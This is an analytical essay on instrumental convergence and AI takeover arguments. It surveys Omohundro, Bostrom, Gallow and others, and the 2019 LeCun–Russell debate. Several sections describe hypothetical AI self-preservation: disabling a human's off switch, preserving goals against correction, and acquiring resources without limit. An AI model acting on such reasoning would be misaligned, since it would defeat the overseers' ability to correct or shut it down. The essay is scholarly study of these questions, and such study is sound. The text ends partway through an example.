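# Instrumental convergence and the claim that a trained AI will seize control

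## Goals, means and the two claims

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate goals, human or machine, have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence or acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the thesis its modern form between 2008 and 2012. They wanted to predict something about advanced artificial intelligence without knowing its goals in advance. Many writers have since used the same name for a narrower prediction, that an AI trained to pursue some objective will seize control of its surroundings at the expense of the people in them. This prediction needs evidence beyond what the thesis requires. Stating the two claims exactly takes a few terms from decision theory and machine learning.

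### Goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone who saves money only to travel, money is an instrumental goal, and if the trip turned out to be free, they would no longer have that reason to save. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, for example, while a machine might not value survival in that way and still have an instrumental reason to keep running, because it can then do more for its final goal.

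"Agent" here means, roughly, a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney (2025) uses the word this way in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. A language model that only answers questions fits this description loosely, but the same model fits much better inside a program that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan, carries it out and revises it as results come in.

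An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so decision theory needs a way to weigh chances. It gives each possible outcome a number, the outcome's utility, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

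Suppose a delivery program has a single final goal, delivered parcels, and each parcel that arrives today counts for one unit of utility. The program can start its round now with one van. It then has a 90% chance of delivering ten parcels and a 10% chance of a breakdown and no deliveries, which gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Or it can spend the morning trying to hire a second van. There is a 60% chance that this works and the program delivers 18 parcels, and a 40% chance that it fails and leaves time for only four. The expected utility is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 4 = 12.4, so a program that maximises expected utility goes after the van. The van is a purely instrumental goal, and a program whose final goal was to collect empty bottles might want it just as much. Now lower the chance of a successful hire to 30%. The expected utility of trying drops to 8.2, and the program starts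 its round with one van, although having a second would help it exactly as much as before. (The two options break even at a chance of about 36%.)

Tarsney points out that an agent can maximise expected utility whatever its ranking of outcomes. The assumption that it does so concerns only what it takes to be rational about means, but it is still a substantial assumption. Some writers argue that any system under enough pressure to perform well will end up behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, because other ways of choosing expose it to sure losses. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument but adopts the assumption because it is standard in this literature.

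### Policies, rewards and training

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The delivery program's policy might be to try for the second van whenever the chance of getting it is above 36%, and otherwise to start the round. A policy can also be random, giving each available action a probability of being chosen.

Developers of modern AI seldom write the policy themselves. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action of an agent, and they let training find the policy. The system starts with a poor policy, often close to random, and the reward function scores the results of its actions. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing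 program, learned chess from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its programmers did not tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Developers of language models first train the model to predict a vast amount of human text, then apply rewards.

The reward function is part of the training process, and a system that has scored well on it may or may not have developed the goal of doing what was rewarded.

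### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. Many people expect a very intelligent machine to recognize a foolish goal and drop it, but the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee this. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or about making paperclips, the stock example in this field. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds the goal of reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron.

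Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent beforehand to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan superbly around his preference, and the thesis requires only intelligence in this narrow sense.

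Bostrom answers the main philosophical objection in the same way. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, then it seems that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to become good. Bostrom replies that a machine might reason flawlessly about means and yet lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. The reply works, but it makes the thesis rather modest. Because the thesis is now about planning ability, someone who believes that wisdom brings goodness can accept it.

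Bostrom also lists exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. The most important qualification is in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. If the thesis is true, we cannot assume that a competent machine will have good values, but the thesis is no basis for predicting which goals an actual machine is likely to have.

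### The two claims

With these terms in place, the thesis and the prediction read as follows.

The *general thesis* is that an agent with any of a wide range of possible final goals has reason to pursue certain shared means, such as survival, resources and power.

*The takeover claim:* an agent produced by training on some objective will seize resources or control at humanity's expense.

(Power, in the formal work on this subject, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. It does not by itself mean control over other people.)

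The general thesis is about possible goals. One tests it by taking a goal, or preferably a large collection of goals, and asking whether a given means would serve them. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine whose task is to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone has destroyed it, and the same holds for making paperclips or proving theorems. Rare exceptions don't refute the thesis, since it claims only that a means serves a wide range of goals. Gallow, for example, describes an agent for which survival is useless, because its only goal is to end its own existence and it can do so at once.

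The takeover claim predicts that a trained AI will seize control. Whether it is true depends on how developers train their systems, what goals those systems acquire, what options they have and how well people guard against them. The general thesis doesn't depend on any of these things, and could be true even if nobody had ever built a computer.

Neither claim implies the other. A machine might seize control because control was one of its final goals, in which case the takeover would not result from instrumental convergence. A machine might also have an aversion to power among its final goals, as Tarsney allows. The general thesis would still hold for other goals, but it would give no reason to expect that machine to take over.

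### How the thesis turns into the prediction

Popular introductions to the subject often present the thesis that agents with different goals will share certain subgoals and then, a sentence or two later, describe a catastrophe. In this example, a program given a hard mathematics problem converts the entire Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. The example goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, who imagined a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers.

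The story illustrates the thesis adequately, because more computing power would help with the proof. But it also makes several assumptions that the thesis does not. The program's only goal is the proof, so it places no value on anything it might destroy. It is capable of converting a planet into hardware and risks little by trying. It also never has enough hardware. Readers who think the story follows from the thesis have accepted all of these assumptions without noticing.

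*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper critical of such scenarios, sums up the usual reasoning by saying that power, resources and self-preservation help with any goal. "Therefore", it continues, people expect future superintelligent agents to "do everything they can to achieve these instrumental goals". Here the single word "therefore" marks the whole step from the claim that some things would be helpful to have to the claim that particular machines will act without restraint to get them.

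Critics also conflate the two claims. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay that disputes the danger, uses "instrumental convergence" to name an argument about the accidental creation of power-hungry AI systems that refuse to let anyone switch them off. On that usage, good evidence that real systems are docile would count against instrumental convergence. Such evidence would certainly count against the takeover claim, but the general thesis is only that a system with goals of the right kind has a reason to resist. A docile system may lack such goals or have stronger reasons to comply.

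To get from the general thesis to the takeover claim, one needs three further premises:

1. The means are worth their cost: the agent does better by its own lights if it goes after survival, resources or power, with all the effort and risk this involves, than if it does something else.
2. Training yields goals of the relevant kind: the systems that developers actually produce have final goals that such means would serve, and no other goals that outweigh the reasons for pursuing them.
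3. The pursuit goes as far as takeover: the agent seeks power in such amounts, and by such methods, that people lose control of their future.

Philosophers distinguish these claims in slightly different ways. Gallow separates them by whether they take costs into account. The usefulness claim, which he calls the "convergent instrumental value thesis", is that survival, resources or power would help achieve a wide range of final goals. The pursuit claim is that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue these things, even after taking the costs and risks into account. The delivery program with a 30% chance of hiring its van fits the usefulness claim but not the pursuit claim.

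Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and adds another. He separates the claim that many agents would pursue power from a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, counts only two further premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed any default tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman system with that tendency would be catastrophically dangerous. He counts fewer premises because he defines convergence by what it would be rational for an agent to pursue, so the thesis itself must address whether the benefits of seeking power outweigh the drawbacks.

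Careful proponents know that these premises need support and state the takeover claim conditionally. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument Thorstad treats as a leading one, sets it out in six steps. First, by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI agents of the relevant power. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build agents with the goals people want them to have than to build agents that lack those goals but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the agents that lack those goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Fifth, the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the end of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects. Thorstad restates the steps as flat assertions but notes that Carlsmith makes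 each one conditional on those before it. The probability of the conclusion is then the product of six conditional probabilities, so a reader can take the argument seriously and still think its conclusion unlikely.

Bostrom's wording in 2012 is similarly guarded. He says an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. It would turn on humanity if it expected to get more digits that way than by cooperating. He also thinks it might be possible, with deliberate effort, to build a superintelligence that values human welfare. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to the takeover claim, saying that existential catastrophe may be the "default outcome" of creating such a machine. Even there, as Gallow observes, he only outlines an argument and marks most of his claims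 as speculative.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of these dangers for more than two decades, is much less guarded. In 2023 he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth will die. But he limited this forecast to AI built "under anything remotely like the current circumstances".

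## The original thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the accompanying conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting anyone who tried to unplug it, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

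The argument starts from self-improvement. A game-playing robot that makes its own software more efficient will play better in every later game, so such a change can be worth far more to it than any single move. But an edit that slightly altered its goal would leave it pursuing the wrong goal for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concludes that the system will study itself closely before it edits anything, and will write its goal down explicitly as a utility function so that later versions of itself keep to it. He also thinks it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a capable system would try to get around any barrier to changing its own code, for instance by building a second program to do the forbidden computation.

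Omohundro then argues that such a system will come to behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Someone with circular preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, can keep spending money on travel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors in a market punish only the inconsistencies they happen to exploit, but a system that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove every inconsistency it has the resources to fix. Bostrom is more cautious. He points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

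The remaining drives follow from the same goal. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More energy and computing power would improve its play, and its goal gives no weight to whoever had them before. Omohundro adds that the robot's behavior depends heavily on how the designers write the goal. If the utility function refers to an internal counter of games won, the robot can increase the counter without playing, but doing so gains it nothing if the function refers to games in the world.

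*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which define a win in terms of board positions, and those positions don't include the program's power supply. Omohundro avoids the objection by assuming a robot that can foresee the effects of its actions and cares about games in the world. So playing to win doesn't by itself show that his argument applies to a system.

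### Bostrom's definition

Four years later Bostrom restated the thesis in terms of reasons rather than drives. He calls something convergent if having it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and if this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that such things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents", not that every agent will pursue them in every situation. Gallow's usefulness claim and pursuit claim correspond to this definition and this inference.

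Bostrom's claim about a "wide range" of final goals doesn't commit him to any proportion, because a wide range can still be a minority of all possible goals.

Bostrom's definition refers to a "wide range" of situations because something that helps an agent in one situation can be useless in another. For example, an agent that can consult a reliable expert may have little use for its own expertise. In the 2014 book, Bostrom changed the end of the definition to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", as the philosopher John Danaher reports in an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The word "situated" makes the prediction about what agents will do also depend on their circumstances.

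Bostrom says "likely" because agents have to notice an instrumental reason before they can act on it. He expects more intelligent agents to notice more of these reasons, so he concentrates on superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human's. Even then, he claims to predict only that the agent will pursue the means, not which particular actions it will take, because a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has thought of.

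Finally, the thesis applies to many agents, but not all. Some will have a final value that rules out the means, will have promised not to use it, or will find that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### The five means

Bostrom's first convergent means is self-preservation. Most final goals take time to achieve, and an agent that still exists later can keep acting to achieve its goal. He claims this only for goals that extend into the future, and he notes that a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker may even conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the world to the stronger.

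The argument for goal preservation, or "goal-content integrity", is that an agent is more likely to get what it wants now if it still wants it later. Bostrom thinks this is more basic than survival for software agents, since a successor with the same goal would serve the agent's purpose just as well. The argument covers only final goals, because any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals when it learns something new. An agent might sometimes have reason to change even its final goals. It might delete part of its utility function if storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It might acquire the final goal of keeping its promises, so that partners who can inspect its goals will trust it in a deal. Or it might have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion, which preserving its present motives would prevent.

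Danaher finds the example of the deal odd because he would expect the agent to keep its old goal and only pretend to have changed it. That might fool partners who can't see its goals, but Bostrom's example assumes that they can. Danaher's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that Bostrom's later argument for catastrophe seems to need stable, overwhelming final goals and loses some force if agents can trade them away this easily.

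Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions. In the standard model, the value of information is the expected utility of the agent's best choice with it minus that of its best choice without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the information would not change any decision. The model ignores the time and energy that thinking takes. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent whose final goal is to remain ignorant of some fact has a reason not to learn it. But an agent with nearly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value enhancement very highly.

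Better technology, the fourth item, means more efficient ways of turning what an agent has into what it wants. The agent also has to learn to use the technology and fit it in with everything else. Bostrom points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, since the machines made cloth cheaper and the weavers' skills worthless. An agent whose final goal was hand-woven cloth would have no use for a mechanised loom. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresaw no use for it, or because it feared the technology would help rebels if its own rule ever broke down.

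Resource acquisition matters most for the takeover claim. Matter and energy can serve almost any goal once an agent has the technology to convert them, and Bostrom argues that an agent may have reason to acquire far more than a modest amount. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on one planet could still use the resources of other solar systems to build defences around that planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. Self-replicating spacecraft would let it do this with few resources of its own, because after the first successful launch the probes would build their own successors.

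One might think that an agent which cares less about the distant future would eventually stop expanding. Bostrom answers this in a footnote. Suppose the agent multiplies anything that happens t years from now by a discount factor d^t, where d is less than one. A probe launched in year t brings a benefit worth b × d^t today and costs c × d^t. The factor d^t appears on both sides, so if b is greater than c the launch is worthwhile in any year. (The benefit arrives somewhat later than the cost, but that only makes b smaller by a constant factor.)

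Another footnote concerns an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent may keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, because it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly. Bostrom says it would do this only if nothing else had a higher expected utility. For example, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has its 32 paperclips, and another round of checks and repairs would raise this to 99.99%. If the checks carry no risk, it runs them. But if gathering the equipment brings a one-in-a-thousand risk that somebody destroys the paperclips, the chance of success falls to 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 99.89%, and the agent does better to stop.

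So the argument for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for an agent that has no rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. Bostrom says that for agents without such technology, expansion may often not be worth the resources it uses, and that an agent that starts late may find everything already taken. The argument fails completely for some goals, such as using as few resources as possible.

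### Derived goals and built-in drives

Omohundro chose the word "drive" because these tendencies, like hunger in an animal, operate unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent might resist through willpower. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

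A public argument on Facebook in 2019 centred on this distinction. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article saying that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence does not produce that drive "any more than horns do". Someone later posted a transcript of the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

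Russell replied with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn it rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance p of switching the agent off before it delivers, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, the agent's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button, however small p is. Russell stressed that he had put no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct into the model.

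The example refutes the claim that a machine must have a built-in drive to act this way. The page *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point with a chess program, which can crush a human player without feeling competitive.

But we can infer very little from Russell's model about what a real robot would do. Zador objected that killing people is risky because others will retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have many other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Both answers are correct, but Zador had identified the model's assumption that pressing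 the button has no downside for the robot.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would add safeguards to the objective. This works in Russell's model. If harming the human carries a penalty of K, the agent presses the button only when p is greater than K, so a penalty of 1 or more is always enough. LeCun compared building a machine without such safeguards to building a car without brakes. He also observed, correctly, that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, but the danger in the model arises before then.

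This is consistent with Omohundro, who said that the drives would be present unless someone counteracted them. The two sides disagreed about how hard it is to counteract them. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, because Facebook had originally given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the dispute was about whether people can handle mismatches between a machine's objective and human values.

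One of LeCun's claims does conflict with the thesis. He said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, and asked how else one could explain why orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate. The claim is wrong about expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent values an instrumental goal exactly as much as it contributes to the final goal, which may be a great deal or almost nothing. Orangutans are weak evidence either way, because domination may not get an orangutan much that it wants. LeCun could still be right about machines that are not expected-utility maximisers.

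### "Most goals" and "all goals"

In a magazine interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. Taken literally, that is false. Danaher's essay makes the same mistake in its "basic rule" that whatever helps an agent across many environments, no matter what its final goals are, is likely to be a subgoal "of all agents". Bostrom introduces his definition with a claim about "almost any" intelligent agent, which is stronger than the "many" in the definition itself.

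This mistake leads to bad arguments on both sides. A critic who describes one machine whose goal is to be switched off has refuted the universal claim but not Bostrom's. A proponent who has shown that resources would help with most goals may assume that they would help with a particular machine's goal. That would probably be true if the goal were picked at random from all possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random.

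The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought that everyone in the 2019 thread should have fixed an environment, stated what kinds of objective they thought an agent might have, and then debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal or that an agent would learn to do it. Russell's model has only one environment and one objective, so it proves that the dangerous case is possible but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

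### The timing problem

LeCun had also proposed that people should be able to correct a machine's objective whenever bad effects appear. If Bostrom is right about goal preservation, the machine has a reason to resist the correction. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not guarantee such a reason.

They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night, before anyone has offered her any, and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She never fails to take a required means to a goal she has, because she no longer had the goal when she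 refused the cake. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that machines will drop their goals. They claim only that an agent that did so would not be instrumentally irrational.

The best reply came from a critic in an online discussion of the paper, who adapted another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is knowingly giving up something necessary for it.

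The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that depriving oneself of a means one will need later is normally irrational, except when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can then happen only after the goal is gone. The critic answers that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, and that Marian neglects to take them while she still has the goal, whatever happens afterwards.

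The reply succeeds for the kind of agent that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, which judges the whole future by its current values. Suppose a paperclip maker can choose between two actions. Both yield ten paperclips today, but one turns it into a cake maker tomorrow, while the other lets it make ten more paperclips. Changing its goal would yield ten paperclips in total and keeping it would yield 20, so it keeps its goal. A different agent might judge each day by the values it will have on that day. It would count tomorrow's cakes as a success, and it might even prefer to acquire a goal that is very easy to achieve.

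The paper is right that means-rationality alone doesn't determine which kind of agent a machine will be. One participant in the discussion argued that developers will probably build agents of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but added that it makes the case for goal preservation depend on the kind of machines people are likely to build, while the thesis was supposed to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

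### The "default outcome"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis as one part of his argument that catastrophe is the "default outcome". *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, examines this argument, which combines three claims. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and so could shape the future as it liked. The orthogonality thesis implies that its final goals might have nothing to do with human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. This could threaten people, because they are made of usable matter, depend on much more of it, and might try to interfere.

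Bostrom hedges this in several ways. The chapter's title is a question, "Is the default outcome doom?", and he attaches no probabilities to the steps of his argument, whereas Carlsmith later did so for his own. The word "default", like Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted", also limits the claim to what would happen if nobody managed to prevent it, and much of the rest of the book is about ways of preventing it.

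The argument that an AI would seize control depends heavily on its having a decisive advantage. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI compares the expected utility of fighting with that of cooperating. An AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. In a 2012 paper that cited Shulman, Bostrom conceded that for a superintelligence that may have powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend".

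## Why a useful thing may not be worth pursuing

Shulman's point about fighting and cooperating applies to every means on Bostrom's list. An agent that could use more computing power still has to decide whether getting it is worth the effort. Bostrom's definition covers only how well an agent would do once it had the means, and Gallow argues that Bostrom can't infer from this that many agents are likely to pursue them.

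### The billionaire and the quart of milk

Gallow's first example is himself. A billion dollars might well help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. So in his case the usefulness claim is true and the pursuit claim is false.

His second example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent might deliver the milk sooner if someone gave it a faster vehicle. But designing one itself would delay the delivery, so it does better to walk to the store.

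People often argue that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to achieve some instrumental goal, and conclude that it will probably try. Gallow thinks this phrase hides the difference between a goal being useful and being worth pursuing. It could mean that the agent would be better off if it succeeded, or that trying is rational. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone relies on a bold claim but retreats to a safer one when challenged. The safer claim here is that success would be useful, and we can infer little from that about what the agent will do.

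Definitions of power can cause the same trouble. Suppose "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without incurring any costs. Then power is useful to everyone by definition, but so are cost-free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to stockpile those. Other writers define power as having more options. Gallow isn't sure that power in this sense is useful to everyone, since more options take longer to consider and people with fewer options may resent whoever has more.

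A superintelligence could acquire resources and technology far more easily than we can, so one might argue that the drawbacks of pursuing them matter less to it. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about its goals. This is only partly right, because greater ability can reduce the drawbacks of a means if we hold the goal fixed. For example, an agent that could design and build a vehicle in a second would barely delay getting the milk by building one. But Gallow is right that we can't assume this for every goal, since an agent that hates building things would still hate it if it could build them quickly.

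### Goals picked at random

Gallow then tests the pursuit claim. He grants two assumptions that he considers open to doubt: that a superintelligence will have final goals, and that, unless someone designs those goals carefully, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible goals. He represents an agent's goals by a utility function that assigns a number to every possible world, meaning every complete way that things might turn out. He then describes a decision and asks how likely random goals are to make each option the best one. If there are n options, an act counts as convergent when the agent's chance of choosing it is greater than 1/n.

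This is a very low bar. In a decision with a thousand options, an act passes if the agent has a 0.2% chance of choosing it. Gallow sets the bar low on purpose, to favor the thesis.

He calls an agent's goals "random" when our beliefs about them meet three conditions. First, every world has the same expected utility for the agent. Second, for each world, a utility some distance above that expected value is as likely as one the same distance below it. Third, learning how much the agent likes some worlds doesn't change our beliefs about how much it likes the others.

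The details also depend on how finely we describe the worlds. Gallow lets the agent care about everything that happens, including which option it chose and how it spent its time. He calls this a "grand world" decision. In a "small world" decision, two different acts can lead to the same outcome, and the agent can't care which act produced it. Gallow thinks the grand world version is the right one for predicting catastrophe. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model of its decision shouldn't exclude that preference in advance.

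Gallow begins with two preliminary results. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible goals favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. In a grand world decision, every act is the uniquely best option for infinitely many goals. Gallow acknowledges that neither result counts against Bostrom's thesis, which is about what agents are likely to do.

The third result does concern likelihood. In a one-off choice between any two acts, an agent whose goals are random in Gallow's sense is equally likely to prefer either one. Every utility function has a mirror image, which turns each utility above the average into one equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses the agent's preference between the two acts, and by Gallow's conditions it is just as probable as the original. So neither act can be convergent, whatever the two acts are.

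### The biases that Gallow finds

When there are three or more options, the agent can be more likely to choose some of them than others, even if it is equally likely to prefer either option in any pair. Gallow finds three such biases, two of which come from decisions with several stages.

The first is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent's utilities are set at random, and it can choose prize a for certain, prize b for certain, or a coin toss between prizes c and d. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of two random numbers, which tends to lie closer to the middle than a single number does, so the coin toss is less often the best option. If all the utilities follow the same bell curve, the agent picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain prize about 35% of the time.

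More generally, Gallow measures how little an act A leaves to chance by the quantity

‖P_A‖ = square root of the sum over all worlds of (probability of the world, given A)²

This number is 1 for a certain prize and about 0.71 for the coin toss. If the utilities follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose an act with a higher number, other things being equal. But the effect is limited, because in a grand world decision with n options, the agent chooses each one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). With three options, even an extremely uncertain one would have at least a 25% chance.

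The second bias is towards goal preservation. Suppose an agent can keep its goals and then choose between a and b, or adopt new goals that will make it choose a. There are three possible histories: it keeps its goals and gets a, it keeps them and gets b, or it changes them and gets a. It will keep its goals if the better of the first two histories beats the third. If all three utilities come from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its goals two times out of three. (The calculation has the agent rank all three histories by its present goals, and whether instrumental rationality requires this is the question at issue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.)

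The third bias is towards acts that leave the agent with more choices later. In a game with five prizes, the agent each day either takes that day's prize, which ends the game, or waits for the next one. Waiting on the first day keeps four of the five prizes available, so if each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent waits that day 80% of the time.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make decisions that have several stages. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent works out what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that into account when choosing now. Gallow finds the third bias in both kinds of agent.

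Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. If anything, he thinks, the first bias counts slightly against enhancement, because an agent can't know in advance what a smarter version of itself will choose to do. The third bias doesn't always favour survival. In Gallow's counterexample, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Far more of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random goals will probably play.

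Gallow considers three arguments that these biases would still make a superintelligence likely to eliminate humanity, and finds each inconclusive. A world without people might be more predictable, but the plan to eliminate them could be very unpredictable, since it depends on how they fight back. Such a world might leave the agent with more choices, but it might also involve fewer, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. And it might contain fewer threats to the agent's goals, but people may threaten some of those goals while helping with others.

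He adds that a bias towards an outcome needn't make that outcome likely. If you ask him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### Does the model leave out the advantage?

When Gallow posted a draft online, one reader objected that it never modelled the kind of action the thesis is about, in which an agent acquires technology or resources early so that it can do more later. The reader accepted that in any pair of complete action sequences, each is equally likely to be preferred, but said that nearly all of the *best* sequences might still begin with "improve technology". Instrumental convergence depends on whether they do, and Gallow's result about pairs doesn't answer that.

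This is correct, and a small example shows why. Suppose a robot has three days to travel along a long road. Each day it can move one kilometre left, move one kilometre right, or stay put. It can instead spend the first day fitting an engine that lets it move any whole number of kilometres up to five, in either direction, on each of the other two days. It can finish at any of seven places without the engine, and at any of 21, including those seven, with it. Suppose the robot cares only about where it finishes, and each of the 21 places is equally likely to be its favourite. Then two times in three it can reach its favourite place only by fitting the engine, and the rest of the time fitting it does no harm.

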